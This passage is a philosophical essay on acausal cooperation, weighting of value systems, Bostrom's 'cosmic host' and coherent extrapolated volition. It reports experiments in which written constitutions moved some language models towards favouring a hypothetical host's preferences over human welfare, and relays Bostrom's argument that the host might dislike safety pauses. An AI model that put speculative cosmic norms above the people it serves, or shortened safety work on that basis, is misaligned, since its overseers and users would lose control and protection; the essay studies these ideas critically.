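Suppose a distant AI controls a billion galaxies and wants crystals to grow everywhere, including in our region. It understands trade and superrationality but would never share anything with anyone. Under the moral argument, it is still a candidate for some influence. Its complaint about being left out would be weak because it already has so much, but if humanity could grow a few crystals with almost no sacrifice, it would be nice to do so. Under the strategic argument, the AI gets nothing, because humanity gains nothing by helping an agent that never cooperates.

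According to Oesterheld, excluding non-cooperators is also safe, because every superrational cooperator knows the rule will never apply to it. He thinks any stricter limit is risky. If humanity looks for grounds to exclude cooperators who are inconvenient to include, similar civilisations are probably looking for grounds to exclude humanity.

An agent may refuse to share because it is powerful. Oesterheld imagines a long list of players who reason alike, each of whom can either take $2 or give $5 to the next player. If nobody knows their position, giving makes sense, because a player who gives can expect that the previous player gave too. But if the players know their positions, the first has no previous player to receive money from and takes the $2. The second expects nothing from the first, so it also takes the $2, and the same reasoning applies to every later player. The strongest civilisation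 is in the first player's position. Once it knows this, it has no strategic reason to share unless it makes updateless choices or committed itself beforehand. Humanity's strategic reasons to share could disappear in the same way if its AI turned out to be unusually powerful.

Some civilisations might be willing to cooperate but not know that anyone else exists. Oesterheld describes universes with such simple laws that their inhabitants see little reason to believe in other universes, so they cooperate only among themselves. He would still include them, since humans are probably unaware of many value systems too and would like the agents who hold those values to help humans anyway.

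CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, by Lukas Gloor, disputes that a builder should include as many kinds of cooperator as possible. Each addition gives more agents a reason to join, but each cooperator gives the builder's values only a proportionate part of its attention, and that part shrinks as more kinds of agent join.

Suppose each kind of agent controls one region and divides it equally among all the kinds. Your kind gets a third of each region if there are three kinds, or a three-hundredth of each if there are three hundred. Either way its shares add up to one region, which is what it started with. According to CLR, the gains come from agents doing what they are best placed to do and from projects that are good according to several value systems. Including more value systems doesn't guarantee more of either, and with three hundred, everyone has to work out what is good according to each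 one.

Gloor therefore advises people to cooperate mainly with value systems they know well. He makes an exception for an agent with unlimited computing power, which would gain most from including everyone because it could find the best way to benefit them all in every situation. A superintelligence would be closer to this ideal than a human, so a long list of value systems is less of a problem if the AI draws it up. But the AI still couldn't observe distant agents, and some of their values might be so hard to guess that including them would achieve nothing.

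### The same weights for everyone

A builder also has to weigh the recipients' wishes against each other and against humanity's. Oesterheld proposes a compromise utility function that is a weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions. He bases this on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the compromise ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so a civilisation could even put all the weight on its own values and still satisfy it.

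Oesterheld argues that cooperators get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their values. Suppose two civilisations in similar positions each count the other's values at 80% of their own. Each can either gain 10 for itself or provide 12 for the other. Each values the other's 12 at only 9.6, so both keep the 10. If they had counted each other's values fully, each would have given and received 12. Oesterheld is moderately confident that any biased weighting wastes gains in this way, but he has no formal proof.

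This goes much further than Bostrom's suggestion of giving others some influence. If Oesterheld is right, a builder who wants the full benefit of cooperation has to give its own values no special priority in the sum. Humans would probably still serve their own values more than this suggests, because they know what those values are. If they have little idea what other agents value, those agents' values will hardly affect their choices, however much weight they carry.

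Impartial weights require a common scale, which utility functions don't provide. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change its choices, but it makes the agent count a hundred times as much in a sum of everyone's utilities. Anyone who proposes equal weights therefore has to choose a scale first, which amounts to choosing the weights.

One common method for putting agents' utilities on a common scale gives each agent's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. Oesterheld objects that this can heavily favour some agents. Suppose one agent divides all outcomes into good and bad, while another cares mainly about a single outcome that is very rarely possible. Most decisions could move the first agent from 0 to 1 but would barely affect the second, so the first would nearly always get its way. Another method adjusts the scale so that every agent's utilities have the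 same variance. Owen Cotton-Barratt has shown that, under certain assumptions, only this method gives every agent the same voting power.

### Three rules compared

Suppose a large civilisation controls a region with 90 units of resources and a small one controls a region with 10. Each civilisation's score in a region is the square root of the units spent there on its goals, and its total score is the sum across both regions. A weighted sum of the two totals is highest when each civilisation divides its region between the two sets of goals in proportion to the squares of the weights.

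| Rule | Part of each region that serves the small civilisation | Large civilisation's score | Small civilisation's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | All of its own, none of the other | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Weights of 9 to 1, by resources | 1.2% | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| Equal gains | 17% | 11.5 | 5.2 |

Equal weights leave the large civilisation worse off than no deal, so it has no reason to agree. Oesterheld makes the same point about a millionaire who compromises with a beggar. Weighting by resources has the opposite fault here. The small civilisation contributes a tenth of the resources but gets only about a hundredth of each region, because squaring turns 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. Weights of 3 to 1 would give it a tenth of each region, and both civilisations would gain, scoring 12 and 4.

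A bargaining solution starts from what each side would have without a deal and divides the improvement. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, which in this case is about 2. The result still depends on the scale of each side's utilities, but rescaling does less harm. If someone multiplied the small civilisation's utilities by ten, equal weights would lower the large civilisation's score to 1.3. The equal-gains rule would still benefit both, with scores of about 12.2 and 3.4 on the original scale.

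Oesterheld leaves several details open, including whether each value system's gains should be proportional to the resources its holders contribute. If they aren't, an agent with very common values may have little reason to join, since others with the same values are already taking part.

The outcome also depends on when the parties set the weights. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents know that a machine will make either strawberry or vanilla cake, but not which. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each can either claim one unit of cake or send the other 1.2 units. If they agree on equal weights beforehand, whoever likes the flavour more gets all the cake and scores 4.4, while the other scores 0, an average of 2.2. If they wait until they know the flavour and then choose weights that benefit both, they score 2.4 and 1.2, an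 average of 1.8. Without a deal, they average 1.5.

CLR doubts that humans could use early weights for this kind of cooperation. People who already suspect that the weights will favour them can't expect those who suspect the opposite to commit as well.

Bostrom lists eight possible ways to distribute votes in a cosmic community. There could be one vote per person, per country, per civilisation, per joule of free energy or per int8 operation (a simple step of computer arithmetic). Extra votes could go to civilisations that arose earlier, have more power or hold certain kinds of preferences. In the example above, the large civilisation would presumably favour votes by energy and the small one votes by civilisation. One vote per person would reward civilisations that produced more people, much as counting every AI rewards making copies unless builders add an origin filter.

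Bostrom warns against picking whichever scheme seems fairest or most appealing to us and insisting on it. He thinks the wider cosmic order would determine how much influence a civilisation may legitimately have, regardless of its own moral views. There is also a strategic reason for caution. CLR calls it "superrationalizing" when people follow a different rule from the one they think they follow. If humanity chose one vote per person because it had many people, its real rule would be to choose whatever favoured it, and it should expect similar civilisations to do the same.

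### Recipients who want others to suffer

Giving everyone a say is much more dangerous if some people are malevolent. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* identifies a serious flaw in a proposal based on Bostrom's parliamentary model. In this proposal, imaginary delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes and negotiate over what the AI should do. If they can't agree, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. This random-dictator baseline looks fair because everyone has the same chance of being chosen.

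Suppose that 1% of the delegates want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. An ordinary delegate scores heaven as 1, an empty future as 0 and hell as −100. If any ordinary dictator would create a heaven for all, the ordinary delegate's average score when talks fail is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so it would do better to accept a future that contained nothing it valued. The malevolent 1% can therefore demand all the resources in return for not creating hell.

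Malevolent delegates gain more power by making more extreme threats. If hell scored −1,000, the average would fall to about −9, and ordinary delegates would accept a future certain to be quite bad for them. In general, if a fraction *f* of the delegates are malevolent, they can demand everything when hell is more than (1 − *f*)/*f* times as bad as heaven is good, which is 99 times if 1% of delegates are malevolent.

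Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital's CEV entry in 2023. He considered it more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

One commenter on Cederborg's post thought the problem probably wouldn't matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and minds designed for happiness might be no more capable of suffering than of joy. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, malevolent delegates would need a majority to demand everything. This argument is less reassuring about distant agents, since nobody knows how common malevolence is among alien AIs.

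Cederborg replied that the problem is more basic than fanatics or the baseline. In his example, Steve is an ordinary person with no special influence over the AI. The procedure gives the AI preferences about Steve, but he has no meaningful say in what they are. The same can happen without a random dictator. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers AIs that always choose an option if it beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. If 51% of people agree about everything, their favourite option always wins, even if it hurts the other 49%.

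Cederborg proposes that everyone whose wishes shape the AI's goals should have meaningful influence over whether it adopts preferences that concern them. He considers this necessary but far from sufficient. Under a similar rule, a distant agent could ask for crystals on a barren planet but couldn't have humans hurt against their will. The rule wouldn't protect new minds that a sadist asked the AI to create, because those minds would have had no part in shaping its goals.

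Builders who let distant agents negotiate could also choose a safer baseline, in which humanity's AI serves humanity if talks fail. A malevolent recipient would then have no chance of becoming dictator, so it couldn't use that threat to extort concessions.

### Whether a contractarian may exclude them

Builders could exclude agents with evil values. One of Bostrom's eight schemes gives more votes to civilisations with certain kinds of preferences, and a builder could use it to give sadists no votes. A filter for human-friendly values would also exclude them, if someone could program one.

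A contractualist can easily justify ignoring a sadist's wish to torture, since the victim's burden is far greater than the sadist's disappointment. But this justifies excluding only that wish, so a sadist who also liked crystals could still have a claim to a few.

A contractarian has more difficulty excluding sadists, because rational cooperation doesn't require decency and sadists can be excellent partners. Oesterheld imagines a game in which twenty pure sadists who reason alike are rewarded with hours of torturing a slave. Each of them rationally chooses to cooperate, which increases the total amount of torture.

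The contractarian can reply that humans would lose so much by permitting torture that hardly any return could compensate them. This makes such a deal unlikely but doesn't forbid it. If sadists offered to spare a million victims elsewhere in exchange for one here, the contractarian would have to consider the offer. Gauthier's version of the theory does rule out Cederborg's kind of extortion. It lets parties bring to the bargain only what they have gained without making anyone worse off, which excludes a power to create hell.

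Excluding every value that humans consider evil would also be risky, because humanity would have to expect similar civilisations to exclude whatever they consider evil, and some of them might be appalled by how humans treat animals. A contractarian could instead exclude only wishes for others to suffer, or for their plans to fail, as an end in itself. Civilisations without such wishes could all adopt this rule without fearing exclusion, just as cooperators can exclude non-cooperators. Humans would have to accept the same limit on their own wishes, including any desire for wrongdoers to suffer purely because they deserve it.

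### What a 1% or 10% share would cost

How much humanity loses by giving away a share of its resources depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. The table shows how much of its total value humanity would lose by giving away some of its galaxies, assuming its AI controls a hundred billion of them.

| How value grows with the number of galaxies | Loss from a 1% share | Loss from a 10% share |
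|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion (linear) | 1% | 10% |
| With the square root | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| With the logarithm, where one galaxy scores zero | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Towards a maximum, half of which one galaxy provides | One part in ten trillion | One part in a trillion |

Bostrom thinks that human values are quite resource-satiable, because we would much rather be certain of getting one galaxy than have a 1% chance of getting a hundred. But this preference doesn't show that we would lose almost nothing by sharing. Someone who valued galaxies by the square root of their number would have the same preference, since a hundred galaxies would be worth only ten times as much to them as one, and a 1% chance of a hundred only a tenth as much. They would still lose about 5% of the total value by giving away 10% of the galaxies. Bostrom's gamble also concerns the first hundred galaxies, while a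 share for others would come out of the last billion or ten billion.

The loss could also fall very unevenly within humanity. Suppose 1% of the galaxies are enough for everyone with satiable values, and the rest would go to people with linear values. If a 10% share came out of the surplus, the first group would lose nothing and the second would lose about a tenth of what they expected. The second group could fairly ask why they should bear the whole loss for everyone else's generosity.

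The first per cent gives recipients with satiable values most of what they could gain. One per cent is a billion galaxies, so even if a million civilisations divided it equally, each would get a thousand. Raising the share to 10% would mainly help recipients with linear values. A builder with satiable values could give this much out of kindness and lose little, but one with linear values would lose another nine billion galaxies' worth of value.

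A self-interested builder with linear values would need a large return to justify giving anything. Suppose that distant civilisations also have linear values, and that the builder values what they would give 1.5 times as much as what it gives up. By the correlation rule, the builder's decision to give would have to raise the chance that they give by more than 67 percentage points. Giving a smaller share doesn't lower this threshold, because the builder's loss and gain shrink in proportion. The builder should therefore give a large share if the correlation is strong enough. Otherwise, even a 1% share is a loss that only the moral argument could justify.

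## From sharing influence to following cosmic norms

Builders who work out how much influence to give other agents assume that the decision is theirs. Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, raised the possibility that the universe already has norms about this, set by agents far more powerful than humans. He developed the idea in his 2024 draft on the cosmic host. If he is right, humanity's AI should not only give other agents some influence but also work out what these more powerful agents expect of a newcomer and mostly comply.

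### Morality as the norms of a community

*Base Camp* treats morality as broadly the same sort of thing as law and custom. People need to predict what will make others angry with them, so they model the norms of their group. Those norms arise through open or tacit agreement, in which powerful and prestigious people have more say. For Bostrom, a society's moral norms are the rules that would describe its patterns of praise and blame if those patterns were slightly idealised. So if villagers condemn whistling only because they mistakenly think it causes droughts, their anger doesn't make whistling wrong.

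Communities sit inside larger ones. Doctors, for example, have professional norms but also belong to a country and to humanity. Bostrom conjectures that the outermost community is the cosmos, whose norms come from the cosmic host, the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. He compares a human to a worker who deals only with a junior manager but should still keep track of what the senior manager wants, because that affects how the junior manager will react.

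The comparison is currently weak because nobody on Earth takes orders from a cosmic host. Bostrom replies that local norms might still depend on higher ones, because someone accused of breaking a local rule can argue that the rule conflicts with a higher one. He concedes that this argument probably won't work if the accusers would agree only after being heavily idealised.

He also guesses that the cosmic norms require us to avoid harming things on Earth that the host is likely to care about, help with cooperation that benefits everyone, and be modest. He thinks we should also secure resources and later put them under those norms' control, which could mean giving up far more than a 1% or 10% share. He would like the AI to look after its makers too, but thinks that "a little might go a long way in that regard".

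### The argument in the 2024 draft

Bostrom's later draft can be set out in four steps:

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may have norms, and it may care what happens in regions it doesn't directly control.
3. We have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
4. We should therefore build any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", which respects the norms and contributes to the wider community.

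Bostrom thinks the first step is probable because a host could exist in several ways. An infinite universe or a multiverse would contain powerful civilisations. If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it would be a host, and so would a god. He also counts superintelligences that humans will create, but these give his argument little support, because the question is how to build them.

Powerful beings could exist without sharing any norms. Bostrom allows for both fully unified hosts and hosts whose members work at cross-purposes. Members might share values because advanced societies converge as they develop, or because most alignment failures produce AIs with the same unintended goal. Members with different values could still coordinate by predicting each other's choices. Even enemies may favour a common rule, as two countries at war may both wish for an arbiter strong enough to stop them.

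The host can use the same method as acausal traders to influence places it can't reach. In its own region, it does something we care about, but only if it predicts that we follow its norms. This gives us a prudential reason to follow them. We would have another if the host might reach us later, or if we were already inside its simulation.

### Three moral grounds for deference

Bostrom offers three moral grounds for respecting the norms, and he needs only one of them to hold. The first, a constitutive ground, is that moral truths might be truths about cosmic norms, or about a somewhat idealised version of them, much as *Base Camp* takes a society's morality to consist of its idealised norms.

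This seems to let the strong decide what is right. Bostrom replies in *Base Camp* that norms protecting the weak may have developed, or that the highest level of morality may require care for them. He also suggests that our word "wrong" may refer permanently to what our own norms condemn, so a society that lived by "might makes right" couldn't make cruelty permissible in our sense of the word. But that reply also counts against deferring to the host. If our norms fix what "wrong" means, alien norms can't change what is wrong, unless our words somehow referred to the cosmic norms all along.

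The derivative ground relies on ordinary moral reasons for cooperation, such as the traveller's reason to leave the train window open when the other passengers have asked for that. Bostrom adds that a guest may have reason to follow odd house rules, and that a new immigrant may have reason to obey mildly harmful laws even when nobody would notice if they broke them.

In each of these cases, though, the newcomer shares a space with the others or has entered theirs. The other train passengers, for example, will feel the night air if the window is open. A civilisation with wishes about a region it will never visit is more like passengers in another carriage who want your window open. The examples fit a simulation much better, since we would then be living in a space that belongs to someone else. For distant civilisations, the derivative ground also needs the claim that empty galaxies don't belong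 to whoever gets there first.

The epistemic ground is meant for people who think moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants or agrees to. The host knows far more than we do about almost everything, and Bostrom asks why a species with our peculiar evolution and troubled history would be better at finding moral truths than a typical member of the host. We can't ask the host, but he thinks it may help to imagine how a moral question would look to observers with a different evolutionary origin. However, the host could know what is right without caring about it. If it consists largely of AIs with accidental goals, its norms may reflect those goals more than its moral knowledge.

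Suppose the host expected every civilisation to turn a tenth of its galaxies into paperclips. On the constitutive ground, we would have a duty to do it. On the derivative ground, we would have some reason to, but the waste might outweigh it. On the epistemic ground, we would have a reason only if the norm expressed the host's moral judgement rather than a preference for paperclips.

### From exchange to deference

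In Bostrom's original suggestion, humanity owns the region and chooses to give part of it away, whereas under cosmic norms it would hold the region on terms set by others. Bostrom writes that a civilisation may be allowed to use a certain portion of its resources for its own purposes, but it would not decide how much its own vote counts.

The difference could be enormous. If the norms gave one vote to each of a million civilisations, humanity's wishes would decide the use of only 100,000 of its hundred billion galaxies. People with resource-satiable values would hardly mind, but people who valued every galaxy equally would lose nearly everything, unless the other civilisations honoured humanity's wishes in their regions too.

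Humans might also have some say in the norms. In *Base Camp*, Bostrom supposes that anyone may contribute evidence and arguments freely, but a civilisation must draw on a budget to have its bare preferences counted. This budget could come from its own strength and resources, a cosmic welfare rule, or a gift from a member of the host. He expects our say to be modest, since "the world is big and we are small".

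Acausal traders give only when they expect a return, whereas Bostrom recommends that a good cosmic citizen act with humility and goodwill. He suspects that a "hard maximizing mindset" may be wrong, and adds, without explanation, that "Game theory may be morally suspect." That remark is in tension with his prudential argument, which depends on the host and humanity predicting each other's choices. It makes more sense if the host cares about motives. *Base Camp* allows that we may be morally required to value what morality demands for its own sake. If so, a builder who complied purely for the reward would not meet that requirement.

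Deference could affect whether and when to build a superintelligence. Humans now have little power to carry out the host's wishes, but an AI that respected cosmic norms would have far more. Bostrom argues that the host may therefore want us to build one, and may dislike delays that greatly raise the chance that we never do. A six-month global moratorium worries him more than a developer with a year's lead pausing for six months to check its safety mechanisms, because the moratorium might become permanent. He also thinks the host may prefer us to solve alignment first, as long as this doesn't greatly raise the risk of never building a superintelligence. A builder who shortened safety work for the host's sake would be relying heavily on a guess about beings nobody has observed.

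### An agreement humans did not make

A contractarian wouldn't reject cosmic norms just because humans had no part in making them. Nobody has signed Gauthier's bargain either, because it is hypothetical. A small country may do well to join a trade treaty that larger countries wrote if joining leaves it better off. Likewise, humanity has a contractarian reason to follow the host's norms if the host gives something valuable only to those who do. That reason disappears if the host would treat humanity the same either way.

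A contractarian would still object to the terms if they were one-sided. The host's members had no need to consider humanity's concessions when they settled their norms, so those norms may be far from what they would have agreed to if humans had taken part. Humanity might be wise to accept them anyway, as a worker with no alternative accepts low wages, but the bargain wouldn't be fair under Gauthier's theory.

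A contractualist would ask whether humans could reasonably reject each norm. Unlike Bostrom's immigrant, who chose to enter the country, humans never moved to the cosmos. Some norms would pass this test even without consent, such as a ban on creating minds that suffer. A norm that left humans with nothing while distant AIs filled our region with paperclips would presumably fail. But the test uses a human idea of fairness to decide which cosmic norms count, and Bostrom warns against insisting on whichever scheme seems fairest to us.

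*Base Camp* also departs from contract theories by holding that institutions, AI systems and even parts of a single person can help shape moral norms. On this view, the content of morality can keep changing as their influence grows or shrinks, so no single deal settles it. The prudential part of Bostrom's later argument is therefore contractarian, but its constitutive and epistemic grounds don't need a contract.

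### Whether there are norms to follow

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique published on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, identifies a series of five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument. The argument requires that some version of rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and aliens behave, that at least some advanced civilisations can coordinate on a large scale, and that they have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must also bind us morally or be prudent for us to follow, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

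Each assumption depends on the ones before it, so the conclusion can be unlikely even if each assumption is fairly likely. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%, and following the norms would be worthwhile only if the benefit, should the norms be real, were more than 32 times the sacrifice. Bostrom thinks even a small chance that cosmic cooperation works would justify some investment. That is a much better argument for a small sacrifice than for handing over most of a region.

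The critique also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm is a standard that several agents understand, expect each other to meet, and sustain through mutual enforcement or restraint. Domination is when agents follow a rule only because someone much stronger can easily force them to. A simulator who could switch us off would give us an excellent reason to obey, but obeying under that threat has little in common with respecting other passengers' wishes on a train.

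Civilisations could form norms in three ways:

- **Contact.** Civilisations meet, and then negotiate, trade or fight. Distance may make this effectively a single encounter, and each side may be able to check only what happens near their shared border.
- **Influence.** A civilisation shapes what others do without governing them directly, perhaps because this takes fewer resources. Bargaining across light years is slow, so the parties would tend to fix their policies in advance.
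- **Correlation.** Civilisations that can't communicate predict each other or adopt similar policies, as in ECL.

Norms based on contact or influence need civilisations of roughly comparable power, because otherwise the strongest dominates. They also need commitments that are credible across interstellar distances, and norms based on influence are less likely if conquest takes fewer resources. Norms based on correlation need civilisations that reason alike and accept compatible decision theories. Of the three, only correlation could bind us to civilisations forever out of reach, and the critique describes it as the most speculative. The critique sets simulations aside here but acknowledges that they might outweigh all of this.

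Many advanced civilisations might also have no wish to influence anyone. Some might hide for fear of attack, and others might lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe made computation more efficient. If the host were only a small part of all the powerful civilisations that exist, we would have less reason to follow its preferences. Aliens might not even share our kind of rationality. The critique cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that evolution doesn't tend to converge on human-like intelligence, and that dolphins don't build radio telescopes because they don't need them.

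The critique proposes a minimal set of norms for civilisations that do cooperate and reflect. These civilisations would keep their beliefs accurate, give some weight to every being that matters morally, prioritise preventing extreme suffering, cooperate with others in proportion to how closely their choices are linked, and avoid irreversible steps. These norms are sensible, but they closely resemble what many people who write about the far future already believe. A host made up of paperclip maximisers might adopt the norm on cooperation and ignore the norm on suffering.

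Builders could deal with the uncertainty by giving cosmic norms a small weight at first and raising it as they learned whether such norms exist and what they require. This is the critique's most practical suggestion. It also brings back much of Bostrom's original idea, because the builders would again decide how much influence others get.

### Testing language models

The follow-up post, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), describes experiments on whether written instructions can make current language models favour the host. The experiments began with a 37-clause constitution, a document describing how an AI should behave, modelled on an early constitution from the AI company Anthropic. Six simulated delegates proposed amendments to every clause. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five of them represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist,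 virtue-ethical and Kyoto School views, and the sixth represented norms of acausal coordination. A language model then merged the amendments into two constitutions, one assuming a 10% chance that the host exists and the other a 90% chance.

The models were then tested on 30 scenarios that language models had written based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each scenario, a model chose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences. It chose first with no constitution and then with one in its prompt, usually three times. The models included Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and several open-weight models.

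Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option 18% of the time, compared with 3–7% for two versions of Claude Opus and 0–11% for two versions of GPT. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35%, and the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 points. Even with the 90% constitution, Gemini ranked the host's option last in 53% of cases. The 90% constitution moved Claude Opus 4.6 only 3 points towards the host. Claude Opus 4.5's focus on human welfare fell by 18 points, but most of that shift went to reducing suffering, which rose by 15.

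These numbers come from a test with only thirty scenarios, so each scenario is worth 3.3 points. A model that consistently changed its answer to one scenario would move about as much as Opus 4.6 did. Gemini's 17-point rise is equivalent to about five scenarios.

The models might have been responding to talk of aliens and simulations without following the argument for cooperation. To check this, the experimenter wrote another constitution that left out the cosmic material and kept only general reasoning about policies and commitments. With this constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option 25 points more often than with no constitution. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose it 26 points more often with this constitution but only 12 points more often with the 90% constitution. This suggests the reasoning matters, but the new constitution also dropped a rule giving absolute priority to preventing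 severe suffering, which may explain part of the difference.

That rule changed several models' choices in a scenario called the Empathy Engine, in which trillions of simulated agents suffer. These models had chosen the host's option without a constitution but abandoned it under the 90% constitution. One version of Qwen wrote that if similar agents everywhere tolerated such suffering, they would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation.

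The experimenter also gave the models questions based on Newcomb's problem. With the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory, Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12 and GPT-5.1's moved 6. Opus 4.5's view of the host barely changed, though, so a model can accept part of the reasoning behind acausal cooperation and still put humans or suffering first when it has to choose.

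In separate conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy instructed to be more sympathetic to the host had essentially given up its position by about the 24th turn. The discussion still produced the useful objection that Bostrom groups powerful aliens with simulators even though they call for different kinds of deference. People might defer to aliens mainly for safety, while people who learned they lived in a simulation would first have to work out what their existing values meant there.

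None of this shows what a superintelligence would discover about cosmic norms. Each scenario told the models which option the host preferred, but a real superintelligence would have to work that out without a host to ask. It would also have its own evidence about whether a host exists, so a probability supplied in a prompt might make no difference. As a simpler check on the current results, the post suggests repeating the test with a constitution of similar length and structure whose reasoning has been subtly scrambled. If Gemini still moved just as far towards the host, the quality of the argument could not explain the shift.

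The results are somewhat more relevant to how an AI comes to care about such norms. Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms where it is prudent, but thinks following them for moral reasons may require an AI with moral motivations of its own. The tested models differed by developer and even between versions from the same developer, which suggests training affects how readily a model defers. A builder who wanted a good cosmic citizen therefore shouldn't assume that intelligence alone will produce one.

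## What coherent extrapolated volition already gives to others

Builders who gave distant agents a share of influence over their AI, or who deferred to a cosmic host, would still have to decide whose wishes guide the rest of what it does. Under CEV, every living human's wishes count. If a project has a thousand members, eight billion people are alive, and everyone's wishes count equally, the members together have one eight-millionth of the influence over their own AI. Some of the reasons for giving so much influence to other humans might also apply to agents who aren't human.

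### How the AI would combine people's wishes

In CEV, Yudkowsky would have the AI look for coherence rather than take a majority vote. Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. It rises as more people agree and as they support the wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, and it falls as more people disagree. In his example, 10% of humanity offsets 60%. He gives no formula for this, but if the AI simply multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much to outweigh the 60%.

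Yudkowsky names three things that weaken a wish. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would turn down a banana tomorrow but complain if nobody offered one. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that the person would want the banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. People would readily accept a short-distance wish once someone explained it, but a long-distance one would baffle them.

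These rules make it easier to block something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. The AI would also need less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than a wide one, but more agreement to steer humanity towards a narrow range than a wide one.

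If humanity turns out not to want anything coherent, Yudkowsky would rather the attempt failed visibly and safely than have the AI force an answer. He expects more agreement than today's politics suggests, because many disputes come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people wish they didn't have. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. But if both sides in a conflict hated the same third group, their hatred would add up too, and that group couldn't offset it without a vote.

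In the same paper, Yudkowsky withdraws some of these rules. He intended CEV only as an "initial dynamic", which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. If every change required a broad compromise, the programmers' first choices would be very hard to undo, so he thought a sufficiently strong win might need the power to rewrite the starting rules entirely. That power makes CEV easier to correct but leaves minorities less securely protected.

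### Why the builders would include everyone

The moral case is mostly about fairness. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. The Arbital entry describes doing what everyone would predictably agree on as "just about the least jerky thing you can do". Programmers could treat others badly even without being selfish. In the entry's example, someone who likes volcano lairs has the AI give one to everybody, which is generous but unfair to people who don't want one. Builders who extrapolated only their friends' volitions would be unfair to everyone else.

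Builders should also allow for their own moral mistakes. Ancient Greeks who programmed their values into an AI might have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages might one day horrify us as slavery does now. However, the risk of such mistakes is a better argument for extrapolating people's wishes than for including everyone. Builders who extrapolated only their own wishes would also correct many of their mistakes, so including others helps only with the mistakes that extrapolation would miss.

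The strategic case for extrapolating the volition of all humanity is that it gives AI projects less reason to fight over the AI's first goals. A group that expects its rivals to build an AI for themselves has a reason to race them or sabotage their work. If every project planned to include everyone, it would matter much less who finished first. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether careful projects would still find something to fight over, but he thinks they could agree not to care while they were unsure.

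People can also agree on a method much more easily before they know what it will produce, because afterwards anyone who dislikes the result has a reason to back out. Arbital's entry describes two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program their figure into an AI, but both could accept an AI that worked out the mass from evidence. Alice and Bob may likewise expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. Alice can't persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's wishes and ignore Bob's unless Carol thinks Alice's are more likely to match her own. Extrapolating everyone's wishes is a Schelling point that all three can accept, and they can arrange checks now on Dennis and Evelyn, who will build the AI later.

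These arguments closely resemble Bostrom's two reasons for sharing with distant AIs. Not being a jerk to other people is a nice thing to do for its own sake, and avoiding a fight and agreeing on a common plan make other people more likely to cooperate. These strategic reasons are much easier to defend on Earth, because people here can watch, help and obstruct each other without acausal trade.

Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. Neither side would ever agree to use the other's values. But each could advise the other to distrust its present opinions and extrapolate the whole world's volition, so he follows that advice himself. As a moral test, this excludes any principle that works only for the person proposing it. The argument is also strategic and resembles superrationality, since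 each side does what it would want a similar reasoner on the other side to do.

An unsigned comment below Arbital's entry disputes that equal votes for living humans are an obvious arrangement to agree on. People could also argue for weighting votes by current influence, or for including everyone who has ever lived, future generations or every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the comment suggests, it would be more natural to give each person just enough influence that they have no reason to defect. A much richer future would make equal votes easier for powerful people to accept if they only want happy, normal lives, but not if they have strong wishes about the rest of the world.

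### The proposal to extrapolate a chosen few

The forum post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* (Phlebas, 2011) argued that the AI should start from a small group of distinguished people, and suggested Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners. Phlebas reasoned that builders might be unable to scan billions of brains, that some people would refuse to take part, and that a clear answer would be easier to extract from a group with similar values. Phlebas also trusted the laureates to be more decent than humanity in general, and thought that many people would see them as a natural choice.

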